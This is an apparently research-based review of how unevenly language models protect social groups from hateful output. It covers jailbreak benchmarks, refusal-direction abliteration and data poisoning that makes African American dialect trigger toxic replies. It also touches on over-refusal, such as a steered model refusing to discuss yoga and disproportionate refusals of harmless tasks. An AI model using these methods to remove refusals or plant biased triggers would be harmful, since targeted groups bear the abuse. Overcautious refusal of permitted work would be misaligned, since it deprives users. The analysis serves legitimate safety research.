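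In their own results, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters resisted 36 per cent of the attacks, more than Qwen with 32 billion, Gemma with 27 billion or GPT-4o mini. Its disparity of 0.059 was slightly lower than Qwen's and, as a proportion of average defence rate, less than half of Qwen's. Size doesn't determine how well or how evenly a model protects people, and the developer's training choices seem to matter more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also suggests this, since its 21 models behaved more consistently within a family than across families, even when their sizes differed.

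A gap between groups also matters little to an attacker if the model's defences are weak. Against the large Qwen model, an attacker would need an average of about 1.4 jailbreak prompts to get an unsafe answer about Black people and 1.1 to get one about people with mental disabilities, so the 24-point gap saves less than one prompt. If a model blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak prompts about one group and 53 per cent about another, a 42-point gap, the averages would be 20 prompts and about 2.

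### Why another audit reports much smaller gaps

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* appeared in May 2026, a few months after MiJaBench, and its headline figures for group gaps are much smaller. Its "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap" reached 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model, compared with MiJaBench's 42 points. The two figures mostly measure different things, so the contrast is weak evidence that the problem had nearly vanished or had never been real.

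The adjusted gap measures how far the make-up of a benchmark distorts the refusal rate for one group. If the prompts about a group are unusually toxic, a model will refuse many of them whatever it has learned about that group. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* corrects for this by weighting toxic and harmless prompts as they occur in the benchmark as a whole:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on toxic prompts × toxic share overall) + (refusal rate on harmless prompts × harmless share overall)

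adjusted gap = observed refusal rate − adjusted rate

For example, suppose that 80 per cent of the prompts about a group are toxic, against 50 per cent of all prompts, and that the model refuses 30 per cent of the group's toxic prompts and 10 per cent of its harmless ones. The observed refusal rate is 26 per cent and the adjusted rate is 20 per cent, so the gap is 6 points, all of it due to the choice of prompts. If half the prompts about each of two groups were toxic, both groups would have a gap of zero, even if the model refused twice as often for one as for the other.

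Some of the audit's other figures are more comparable to MiJaBench's. The audit reports how often toxic prompts about each group led to harmful answers on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hateful and harmless statements about minorities. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.20 per cent of the prompts about women and 0.04 per cent of those about Muslims. The highest rate for any group was 8.99 per cent, for mental disability in Airavata, an Indian model. Even these gaps are much smaller than 42 points.

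Jailbreaks are the most likely explanation for the rest of the difference. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used existing benchmark prompts without jailbreaks, and most models gave so few harmful answers that the rates could differ little between groups. MiJaBench took its English source texts from the same ToxiGen collection and also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but it wrapped the texts in jailbreak prompts containing explicit demands for prejudice. The models gave harmful answers far more often, and the gaps between groups became visible. A model that looks equally safe for all groups in an ordinary audit may therefore protect them very unequally when jailbroken.

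The smaller figures also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Two language models scored every answer in the audit, and their scores correlated strongly across the tested models for unnecessary refusals (0.990) but weakly for harmful compliance (0.356). Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate of harmful answers on ToxiGen was 0.11 per cent according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to the other. This tenfold difference is larger than any of the group differences reported for the model, so its ranking of groups could easily change with the judge.

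*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that models across its sample protect disabled people worst. Airavata's results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek-R1-7B had its highest rate for prompts about Jews, and Llama 3.1 8B had its highest for prompts about women. MiJaBench is stronger evidence that models protect disabled people poorly, even though its source texts are mismatched.

Refusals of a harmless task may help explain why some groups get more protection. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* compared each category's share of unnecessary refusals with its share of the hateful posts that nine models were asked to clean up. A ratio of 1 means refusals were proportionate. Nationality scored 1.63, religion 1.49, political ideology 1.36 and disability 0.99. The posts differed between categories in more than the group named, so their content may explain part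 of the differences in refusals. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if models had learned to treat certain subjects as warning signs, regardless of what the user wanted.

### Choosing between groups instead of attacking one

Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on CLEAR-Bias, a set of short questions and incomplete sentences that invite a choice between two groups, such as young and old people. The set has 200 basic prompts in ten categories, and seven kinds of jailbreak expand it to 4,400. None of the prompts asks for abuse, so the results show how readily a model applies a stereotype but are only indirect evidence of whether it would help someone attack a group.

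The safety score is the average of two measures. Robustness is the share of answers that refuse or reject the stereotype. Fairness is 1 minus the difference between the shares of stereotyped answers and reversed ones. A model that always refuses scores 1, one that always picks the stereotype scores 0, and one that splits its answers evenly between the stereotype and its reverse scores 0.5.

Before any jailbreak, religion had the highest average score, 0.70, followed by sexual orientation at 0.65. Socioeconomic status scored 0.31, disability 0.25 and age 0.24. Combined categories also tended to score low, and gender and sexual orientation together scored 0.42. With only 20 basic prompts per category, one answer can change a model's robustness score by 0.05, but the gap between religion and disability is too large to depend on a few answers. The disability result also agrees with MiJaBench,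 which used a quite different task.

Jailbreaks narrowed the gap by lowering the scores of the best-protected categories. The average score across the ten models in the published results fell to about 0.44 for religion and about 0.48 for sexual orientation. The score for disability did not change, because Cantini and colleagues attacked a category only if the model had scored at least 0.5 on it, and no model had done so for disability. They also kept only the lowest score from any of the attacks, which overstates the effect of a typical jailbreak. The narrowing is therefore partly a result of the procedure, but it fits the idea behind artificial parity that a strong attack can make protection more equal by removing it from the groups that had it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a follow-up with the same benchmark in which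 models that reason explicitly before answering were more vulnerable.

### Training that extends protection to an unseen group

If models learn to refuse abuse one group at a time, a developer would have to include every possible target in the training data. Brito and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to test whether protection could spread beyond the groups in the training data. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely. The preferred answers were Gemini's refusals, and the rejected ones were the harmful answers that Llama had given to MiJaBench prompts.

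In one experiment, the training data included no prompts about Native Americans, yet training raised Llama's defence rate on roughly 2,000 prompts about this group from 0.32 to 0.73. In another, the data left out the strategy that presents hatred as a logic exercise, and the defence rate against that strategy rose from 0.06 to 0.39. At least in this model, then, weak protection did not come from a lack of capacity, and a developer could improve protection for a group without collecting examples about that group.

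Brito and colleagues say that the model learned a general concept of harm, but it may instead have learned to recognise MiJaBench's prompts. One language model wrote all of them from similar instructions, and in the first experiment the training data still included every strategy and kind of setting. The smaller improvement against the unseen strategy suggests that familiarity with the style of attack accounts for some of the improvement, though 0.39 is too large a rate to dismiss.

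The model may also have become more likely to refuse anything that mentions a minority. The study included no harmless prompts, so its results can't distinguish this from better judgement. Settling this would require testing the trained model on jailbreaks from another source and on ordinary questions about Native Americans. It would also help to leave out other groups in turn, since Native Americans were close to the average in the original results, unlike disabled people.

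### The lack of tests on current models

No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the strongest models available in late 2026. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B are now old, and the open-weight models in MiJaBench are mostly small. Developers have since changed how they train models to refuse, so the particular rankings of groups may no longer hold.

The evidence on newer models is indirect. *Hearsay* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini models to diagnose patients from medical images that were not attached, so a model could either refuse or invent a diagnosis. It varied the patient's description across 13 demographic groups. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, the refusal rate depended on the description. The association (Cramér's V) was as high as 0.92 for Claude with skin images, and between 0.21 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. Demographic details can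 therefore affect refusals in recent models, but a model that guesses a diagnosis more often for some patients will not necessarily write abuse about them more often. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) breaks hateful text down by identity group and includes GPT-5-nano, but that is a small model and the paper is mainly about hate detectors.

Repeating these experiments with plain requests might reveal very little. *PersonaHate* (2026) sent direct requests for hate speech about 34 groups to three commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused every request, and GPT-4o mini refused 96.2 per cent. Refusal rates that high leave little or no difference between groups to measure. Adding invented personas to the requests lowered the refusal rates for all three models. Differences between groups could have appeared there, but the published figures combine all 34. A useful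 repeat would need jailbreaks that succeed reasonably often, the same wording for every group, and separate results for each group.

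## Experiments that remove refusal inside the model

Jailbreak prompts make a model answer more often, but they also change the wording of the question. Researchers who suppress refusal inside the model can keep the original wording and see which groups the model associates with crime, competence or terrorism. These associations differ from hateful text written on request, but a jailbroken model can draw on them.

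### The refusal direction

As a model processes a request, each layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers. The list can be pictured as a position in a space with one dimension for each number. Arditi and colleagues compared the average position for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction points from the harmless average to the harmful one. In 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, erasing the component of the activity along this direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding it increased refusals, and one model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

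The edit removes one direction out of thousands and adds no new text or examples, so it should leave most of what the model has learned in place, including its stereotypes. Arditi and colleagues' tests of other abilities mostly fit this. For the largest model in each family, scores in general knowledge, science and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and on which the same models' scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so the most consistent side effect was on the subjects closest to hate speech.

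Stereotypes are also hard to remove on purpose. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed internal features that carry demographic information and measured how strongly a model still linked occupations to demographic groups. Removing gender features had almost no effect on the bias for most occupations. Removing race features reduced the bias for some occupations and shifted it for others. If stereotypes are scattered across the model in this way, an edit aimed at refusal is unlikely to remove them by accident.

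*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) is a more direct comparison, in which political associations survived abliteration. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, questioned two heavily compressed models and their abliterated copies about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Before abliteration, NVIDIA's Bolt model agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with probability 0.91 in the Simplified characters of mainland China, but 0.06 in the Traditional characters of Taiwan. Abliteration changed its scores by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. After abliteration, the other model, from the Qwen family, stopped refusing questions about 1989 and moved somewhat towards Taiwan's position, but it still affirmed Beijing's claim to Taiwan in English and in both kinds of Chinese characters.

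Refusal also depends on the persona a model adopts. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed two small models towards a compliant persona. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, although the persona direction overlapped little with the refusal direction. More than half of its answers were then incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful material. Arditi and colleagues also concede that the direction they identified might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. If so, erasing it could change how a model handles harmful subjects as well as whether it answers. Attempts to remove refusal can also fail. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that edited versions of newer open models still refused between 0.6 and 90.1 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the model and the method.

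### Forced choices among ten groups

Refusals can distort a comparison even when they are fairly rare. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120B to divide rewards between two arbitrary groups, as in a classic psychology experiment. In one version, the model refused 23.8 per cent of the time without an assigned persona, but only 2.5 or 1.9 per cent of the time with one. Anyone who analysed only the answers would be comparing samples with different shares of responses missing because of refusals.

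"Silenced Biases", a November 2025 paper by Himelstein and colleagues, deals with this problem by suppressing refusal and then making the model choose which of ten groups best fits a description. Of the 30 descriptions, ten are favourable (such as a strong job candidate), ten are hostile (a healthcare scammer) and ten are neutral (a person who drinks water). Combining them with 16 categories of groups and ten wordings produces 4,800 questions. The categories include nationality, religion, race, body type, politicians, made-up words and placeholder names.

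Himelstein and colleagues tested ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They suppressed the refusal direction while the models were running, without changing their weights. An answer counted as valid if it named exactly one of the ten groups. The table shows the percentage of questions with a valid answer for seven of the models.

| Model | Refusal intact | Refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
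| Qwen-14B | 12.85 | 94.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.81 | 99.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.63 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.73 | 98.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.42 | 97.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.88 | 99.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.25 | 99.98 |

A question counted as answered in these percentages if any of several attempts produced a valid answer. The researchers estimated the refusal direction ten times from different samples of prompts and applied each version in two ways, so every question had 20 attempts. They also gave the unmodified models repeated attempts, so the contrast for Qwen-14B is real, but a single attempt would succeed less than 94 per cent of the time.

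Once Qwen-14B answered, it disproportionately chose Muslims for terrorism and chose overweight people for most of the hostile descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose Black people as prisoners likely to reoffend and Americans as strong job candidates. Less predictably, Gemma 7B always chose Americans as hate-group leaders, and Llama 2 13B usually chose non-binary people as honest patients. Neither the size nor the age of a model reliably predicted how uneven its choices were.

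The word "silenced" fits some of these models much better than others. Himelstein and colleagues define a silenced bias as one that appears on questions the model at first refuses. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer to 92.25 per cent of the questions with its refusals intact, so anyone who asked a few times could already see most of its preferences. The paper's opening examples, including the one about reoffending, nevertheless come from this model.

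### Two measures of uneven choice

Himelstein and colleagues measure unevenness in two ways. The gap between the highest and lowest choice rates is called the demographic parity difference (DPD). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole set of choice rates with an even split. For ten groups with choice rates p₁ to p₁₀,

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / 0.1)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A group with a choice rate of zero adds nothing to the sum.

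If a model chooses every group 10 per cent of the time, both measures are zero. Suppose instead that it chooses one group 55 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 5 per cent of the time. The DPD is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50, and the KL divergence is

0.55 × ln 5.5 + 9 × 0.05 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.94 − 0.31 = 0.63 nats

Two models can have the same DPD but different KL divergences. A model that splits its choices equally between two groups and never picks the other eight also has a DPD of 0.50, but its KL divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The DPD uses only the most and least chosen groups, whereas the KL divergence uses all ten and so reflects that eight are never picked.

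The paper's examples use a third figure, "fairness deviation", which is easy to misread. Llama 3.1 8B's choice of Black people as likely reoffenders has a deviation of 460 per cent. This is the increase relative to the even rate of 10 per cent, so the actual choice rate is

10% × (1 + 4.6) = 56%

By the same conversion, the 810 per cent deviation for American job candidates corresponds to a choice rate of 91 per cent. The highest possible deviation is 900 per cent.

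Each example rests on up to 200 answers. In a sample of that size, a model choosing at random would have a DPD of about 0.07 by chance alone. A choice rate of 56 per cent is far more than chance would plausibly produce. However, the 200 answers come from only ten wordings repeated under slightly different interventions, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent answers would.

Neither measure accounts for which group the model chose or what it chose the group for. Qwen2.5-7B picked white people as most likely to sleep at night 83 per cent of the time, which scores as badly as picking a religion for terrorism 83 per cent of the time. Himelstein and colleagues found that every distribution they tested was uneven to a statistically significant degree. Their categories include made-up words and placeholder names, so an uneven choice cannot by itself be evidence of prejudice.

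### Whether suppressing refusal reveals bias or adds it

Himelstein and colleagues argue that suppressing refusal exposes preferences the model already has, while jailbreak prompts introduce others. If so, a test that uses a jailbreak prompt partly measures the effect of the prompt, and the gaps between groups in swapped-target results obtained with jailbreaks could depend on which attack the researchers picked.

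The evidence about jailbreak prompts comes from only two runs of one attack, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the end of a question. The researchers applied both runs to three models. The runs got past refusals about equally often but produced visibly different DPD scores, which suggests that the added string influenced the choice of group. Two runs are enough to show that this can happen, but not that it happens with role-play, templates or other common jailbreaks, and some of the difference might be sampling noise.

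To support the other half of the claim, Himelstein and colleagues cite agreement among their ten versions of the refusal direction. The sets of groups a model chose under any two versions overlapped by at least 75 per cent. But they derived each version from 128 harmful prompts drawn from the same pool of 256, so any side effect of the direction itself would probably appear in all ten. They also used different measures for the two methods, comparing jailbreak runs by DPD and versions of the refusal direction by overlap.

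They also checked that the prompts used to find the direction did not mention social groups. This rules out one obvious source of contamination, but the direction could still be related to bias inside the model. In an earlier study, *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) estimated directions for gender, racial and religious bias, and all of them pointed partly away from refusal. Subtracting refusal should therefore push a model slightly towards bias, though the effect seems to have been weak in practice. When Lu and Rimsky subtracted refusal alone, the model completed sentences about people's jobs with generic answers such as doctor, lawyer or engineer. It produced clearly more biased sentences only when they also added a bias direction.

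#### Stable scores on an existing test

The most direct check in "Silenced Biases" used BBQ, a bias test whose questions often lack the information needed to answer them. Suppressing refusal in Llama 3.1 8B left its bias scores much the same. Higher scores mean more bias. The physical appearance score fell from 15.51 to 15.13, and the race score rose from −1.15 to −0.48.

These scores offer little reassurance because the intervention reduced refusals on the ambiguous questions only from 73 to 69 per cent. When Himelstein and colleagues removed the option of answering "unknown", suppression cut refusals from 69 to 37 per cent and more extreme biases appeared. They interpreted these as biases that refusal had been hiding, but the result would look the same if the intervention had created some of them.

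A better test would measure whether suppressing refusal changes a model's answers to questions it already answers. The forced-choice questions would be suitable for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered most of them without refusal suppression.

### Side effects of abliteration

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, ran a test of this kind on a subject unrelated to social groups. The study compared two recent models, one Gemma and one Qwen, with an abliterated copy of each. The models predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week. The originals and copies received the same prompts and the same 18 weeks of market information, and made 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused, so abliteration could not reveal answers that refusals had been hiding.

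Abliteration still changed the predictions. The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that abliteration would shift optimism before collecting the data. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own predictions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the models could predict the market, and the edited copies followed instructions about as well as the originals, so general damage probably doesn't explain the changes.

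Ko's results suggest that at least part of this effect could be described more simply as a greater tendency to agree. The abliterated Bolt model said yes more often to statements on both sides of the dispute over Taiwan, including pairs that contradict each other. A model with this tendency might also predict more often that shares will rise. Fafuła mentions a general shift towards positivity as a possible explanation but did not test it.

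Both findings are evidence against the idea that removing refusal simply reveals a model's existing preferences. They cast more doubt on small preferences reported in "Silenced Biases" than on large ones. If the side effects in a choice among ten options are comparable to those in the share predictions, they could not turn an even 10 per cent into 56 per cent, but they could easily account for small differences between groups or change which group comes second. The comparison is loose, because Fafuła tested only one supplier's abliterated models, which were permanently edited, on a single task in Polish. Fafuła's result is still better evidence about side effects than the BBQ result, because refusal could not have been masking the behaviour it measured.

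The same side effects could matter to an attacker. Fewer expressions of doubt might make a false accusation more persuasive, and a model that agrees more readily might accept a false premise about the victim. None of these studies tested either possibility.

### What a forced choice shows about harmful prose

A forced choice can show that a model links a group with an idea, but it can also exaggerate the strength of the link. Suppose a model gives one group a 12 per cent probability and each of the other nine about 9.8 per cent. If the software always outputs the most likely answer, the model will choose the first group every time. Less extreme settings exaggerate the link in the same way, but to a lesser degree. A 90 per cent choice rate may therefore reflect anything from a slight preference to a near-certain association.

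The format of a question also affects how often a model refuses and how often its answers are stereotyped. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats, without removing refusal. When GPT-5.4-mini had to allocate authority or resources between groups, it refused 22.9 per cent of the time and gave the stereotyped answer whenever it did not refuse. When it completed sentences about the same groups, it refused 1.6 per cent of the time and 57.4 per cent of its answers were stereotyped, not far above an even split. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, most of its answers went against the stereotype.

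Kumar and colleagues, who work for an AI security company, conclude that models suppress stereotypes in obvious tests and reproduce them in subtle ones. Their own figures don't fully support this, because the stereotyped share averaged 98.0 per cent when models allocated authority or resources and 81.5 per cent in the subtler sentence completions. The figures do suggest that results in one format are a poor guide to results in another, even when both tasks are short. A one-word choice is an even weaker basis for predicting a page of hostile prose.

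The few examples of prose from models without refusals suggest that removing refusal may produce text that is bland, or text that is fluent but not specific to a target. Lu and Rimsky got bland sentences. Arditi and colleagues got Llama 3 8B to write a fluent defamatory article about a US president's supposed drug addiction, which the model had refused to write before the edit. Their request did not name a president, and the published excerpt has a placeholder for the name. The model invented sources and used the tone of a scandal story, but an attacker could use the same article against any president.

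The forced-choice results matter to an attacker mainly when the request leaves the target open, or when the strength of an association affects how detailed the abuse is. The second possibility is plausible because a model that strongly links a religion with terrorism may need less prompting to write about that link. Researchers could test it by collecting forced choices and written attacks from the same models and checking whether the choices predict the attacks.

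#### Whether an even choice is the right standard

An even split is a convenient baseline for detecting a preference but a poor definition of fairness. When Qwen2.5-14B had to pick a genocidal dictator from a list of politicians, it chose Vladimir Putin 97 per cent of the time and cited military action in Crimea and Syria. Under that definition, a perfectly fair model would name every politician on the list equally often, whatever they had done. Himelstein and colleagues accept that later work could compare choices with context-dependent distributions.

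Questions about protected groups have a different problem. If a model were asked repeatedly which race is most likely to reoffend and picked one at random each time, it would score zero on both measures, yet every answer would be a racist claim. The sensible response is to reject the question, and Kumar and colleagues say the same of forced choices between groups in their tests. Suppressing refusal prevents the model from rejecting the question, so the experiment can only compare bad answers with each other. This is acceptable for studying what a model associates with each group, as long as nobody takes a low score as a sign that the model is safe.

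### Slurs that were absent from the altered training data

Altering a model's training data is another way to weaken refusal. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary training data for two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each harmful example paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English with a toxic reply based on one of ten stereotypes about Black Americans. The aim was to make the dialect itself trigger hostile replies, so that users would be targeted based on how they wrote.

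This worked, but unevenly. With 200 harmful examples among about 4,000 ordinary ones, an automatic toxicity score for the larger model's replies rose from 5.30 to 35.07 for prompts in the dialect, and from 0.80 to 4.47 for the same prompts in Standard American English. When the researchers used about 15,000 ordinary examples, the larger model scored 16.58 with 50 harmful examples but only 2.43 with 200. These erratic results make it hard to say how much altered data an attacker would need.

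The models' responses to direct requests for racist content are more relevant to jailbreaks. The original models refused every request, but the altered models complied, often on the first attempt. Their answers included racial slurs that appeared nowhere in the added examples, so the slurs must have come from earlier training. This fits Weidinger and colleagues' account of toxic output.

Abbas and colleagues also say that their method adds no toxicity of its own. Their description of the data contradicts this, since every harmful example contained a toxic, stereotyped reply. The training could have taught the models hostility towards Black people as well as weakening their refusals, and both effects may have contributed to the slurs. Abliterating the same two models and sending them the same requests would help to separate these effects, because abliteration weakens refusal without teaching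 stereotypes. The paper also does not report how many requests produced slurs.

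## Labelled collections of text from jailbroken models

HateBench and PersonaHate are two large collections of text from jailbroken models, with every answer labelled hateful or not hateful. Both cover the same 34 groups, so they show how often a model that complies produces hate, and about which groups. It is harder to tell from them whether the hate fits its target.

### What a jailbreak changed in HateBench

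*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,016 outputs from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers took six short requests that earlier research had used to test ChatGPT for toxicity, and inserted the name of each group they studied. Three requests asked for something negative about the group and three for something positive or neutral. They sent each request three times without a jailbreak and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts. Two of the researchers labelled every output using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which includes demeaning or discriminatory language as well as attacks, and a third settled disagreements.

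| Outcome | Plain requests | Inside a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,281 (35%) | 1,897 (26%) |
| Answered, not hateful | 2,051 (56%) | 2,146 (29%) |
| Answered, hateful | 340 (9%) | 3,301 (45%) |

The jailbreaks mainly affected what the models wrote when they answered. Among answered requests, 14 per cent of outputs were hateful without a jailbreak (340 of 2,391) and 61 per cent with one (3,301 of 5,447). Refusals fell by only nine percentage points. If only the refusal rate had changed, about 11 per cent of all outputs with a jailbreak would have been hateful, instead of 45 per cent.

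One reason is that a model can comply with a prompt but produce text that is useless for abuse. For example, a text from Vicuna, one of the open models, acknowledges that some people dislike Muslims and then calls for respect. The jailbreak prompts also added hostility by telling the models to play a foul-mouthed character with no scruples, but the resulting text was not always hateful. More than half of GPT-4's non-hateful texts contained swearing, and some were profane compliments.

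The 61 per cent is hard to interpret because half the requests did not ask for anything negative. If every hateful output came from a negative request, then about 90 per cent of the negative requests inside jailbreak prompts succeeded. The true figure is probably lower, since a model playing a hostile character may insult a group it was asked to praise. The labels are fairly reliable. The labellers' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.846 overall but only 0.610 for the open model OPT, whose output is often fragmentary.

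### A repeat with newer models

The models and jailbreak prompts in HateBench are now old. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the procedure in 2026 with the same six models and three more. GPT-4, which had produced more than 300 hateful texts in the original study, produced none. GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 to 455 because only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked on it. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, also produced no hateful text. Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts from 1,836 requests, the most of any model.

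The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. GPT-5-nano answered 315 of its 1,836 requests and GPT-OSS-20B answered 316. Since 306 of the requests were positive or neutral and had no jailbreak prompt, the two models probably refused nearly everything inside a jailbreak prompt, including requests for praise. They may simply recognise the two jailbreak prompts, which have circulated for years. A newer jailbreak could give a very different result, as could removing GPT-OSS-20B's refusal behaviour.

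GPT-5-mini labelled the new outputs in place of people. On the original HateBench texts, its labels matched the human labels 86.4 per cent of the time. It marked 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful ones as non-hateful, so the new counts for the older open models are probably somewhat too high.

### Why the hate share for a group is not a measure of bias

The table gives the percentage of answers labelled hateful for eight of the 34 groups in HateBench, its repeat and PersonaHate.

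| Group | HateBench | Repeat | PersonaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61.5 | 48.5 | 4.5 |
| Christians | 61.2 | 54.8 | 5.1 |
| Atheists | 53.4 | 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Muslims | 53.0 | 53.2 | 22.8 |
| Jews | 49.0 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| Women | 46.9 | 41.2 | 19.8 |
| Black people | 41.2 | 44.1 | 15.8 |
| Bisexual people | 33.6 | 41.7 | 12.6 |

In HateBench, men have the highest share of any group and bisexual people the lowest. These shares don't show that the models are most prejudiced against men, because they leave out refusals and combine results from six models, from plain and jailbroken requests, and from requests for praise and for abuse.

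Leaving out refusals can reverse the ranking of two target groups. Shen and colleagues sent 324 requests about each group. The models answered 208 of the requests about Jews and 224 of those about women, and 102 and 105 of those answers, respectively, were hateful. The share of answers that were hateful was higher for Jews (49% versus 47%), but an attacker would have obtained slightly more hateful texts about women.

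Counting hateful texts per request removes this problem. The requests differed only in the group's name, so the count works as a small swapped-target test. The models produced 147 hateful texts about men and 77 about bisexual people, a difference too large to be explained by chance. This fits Khorramrouz and Levy's finding that models refuse requests targeting men less often. The difference doesn't show what the models associate with either group, because a low count can result from more refusals, milder answers or stricter labelling. GPT-3.5 wrote about 30 per cent of the hateful texts, so its behaviour strongly affects every group's count.

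The repeat found a narrower range, from 38.9 to 54.9 per cent, with the highest figure for white people. Its automated judge, GPT-5-mini, may explain part of the change. Measured against the human labels, the judge's F1 score for detecting hate ranged from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians.

### PersonaHate: many answers, little hate

*PersonaHate* has a much larger collection and nearly the opposite ranking of groups. Its personas are short descriptions of an imagined speaker, not of the reader or the victim. GPT-4o inferred 1,285 of them from hateful posts on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and another 1,000 came from a general-purpose collection. The researchers then asked eight models to write a few sentences in which the speaker gives a private opinion of a group.

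Adding a persona to a request worked as a jailbreak. In a separate comparison of 3,400 requests with personas and 3,400 without, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 96.2 per cent without personas and 29.5 per cent with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash still refused 79.9 per cent of the requests with personas, and Claude 3 Haiku refused 87.7 per cent. Those requests also presented the task as fiction, so the personas may not explain the whole drop in refusals.

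For the full collection, the researchers sent each model 155,380 requests, half for positive opinions and half for negative ones. They kept 791,283 answers, of which 13.9 per cent counted as hateful. That figure is low partly because half the requests were for positive opinions, but many negative opinions weren't hateful either. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 99.2 per cent of its requests, so it must have answered nearly all of the negative ones, and 18.7 per cent of its answers were hateful. Even if every hateful answer came from a negative request, no more than about 38 per cent of its negative opinions were hateful.

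The gap is probably wider for GPT-4o mini. It answered 70.5 per cent of the requests, and 3.6 per cent of its answers were hateful, or at most about 5 hateful texts per 100 negative requests. The paper also gives its hateful share as 21.3 per cent with the 4chan personas and 6.8 per cent with the general ones. Those figures are incompatible with 3.6 per cent overall, and would raise the maximum to about 21 per 100. With either set of figures, using the fall in refusals to measure the hate available from GPT-4o mini would overestimate it several times over.

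Part of the gap comes from the task, because an ordinary character can hold a low opinion of a group without attacking it, whereas the HateBench prompts required vulgarity. The labelling rule also matters, because a text counted as hateful only if at least four of six automated judges voted that it was. Another 11 per cent of the texts received two or three votes, and counting those as hateful would have raised the share from 13.9 to about 25 per cent. Four of the judges were also among the eight models that wrote the texts. In a check of 400 texts, the judges' result matched the majority of three human readers 87 per cent of the time, but the readers often disagreed with one another. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.41.

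#### More refusals and more hate for the same group

The results for Jews show why refusal rates, the measure that swapped-target tests use, can mislead on their own. Of the 36,560 requests about each group, the models gave no usable answer to 44 per cent of those about Jews, the highest proportion for any group, and 29 per cent of those about men, the lowest. Yet the collection contains 5,515 hateful texts about Jews, more than about any other group, and 1,166 about men.

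The personas probably explain much of this. More than half of them came from a forum where hostility to Jews, Muslims and migrants is common, and a model imitating such a speaker is likely to target the same groups. The judges may also have been quicker to label texts hateful when they were about groups that often suffer hate. HateBench used no such personas, which may be why men and Christians rank so high there. In both collections, the amount of hate a group receives depends partly on the jailbreak, and an attacker can choose one that suits the target.

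### Whether the hateful text is specific to its target

Neither collection has a label for how specific a text is to its target. Shen and colleagues observe that the models used stereotypes as well as profanity, and they print one hateful example from each of the six models. One calls a group stupid and would fit any group on the list. Another makes a sexual accusation that depends on the group's orientation. A third complains about crime and the cost to society, and would fit immigrants, refugees or migrant workers equally well. Six hand-picked examples can show that both generic and target-specific text occur, but not how common each is.

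*PersonaHate* measures how varied its hateful texts are. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average distance between hateful texts about the same group. The average was 0.580 in PersonaHate and 0.512 in HateBench, and PersonaHate's texts were more varied for 32 of the 34 groups. Variety helps an attacker who wants many posts that don't look copied. It doesn't measure how specific the posts are to their target, since a hundred differently worded insults can all be generic, and an accusation can be highly specific however often it is repeated.

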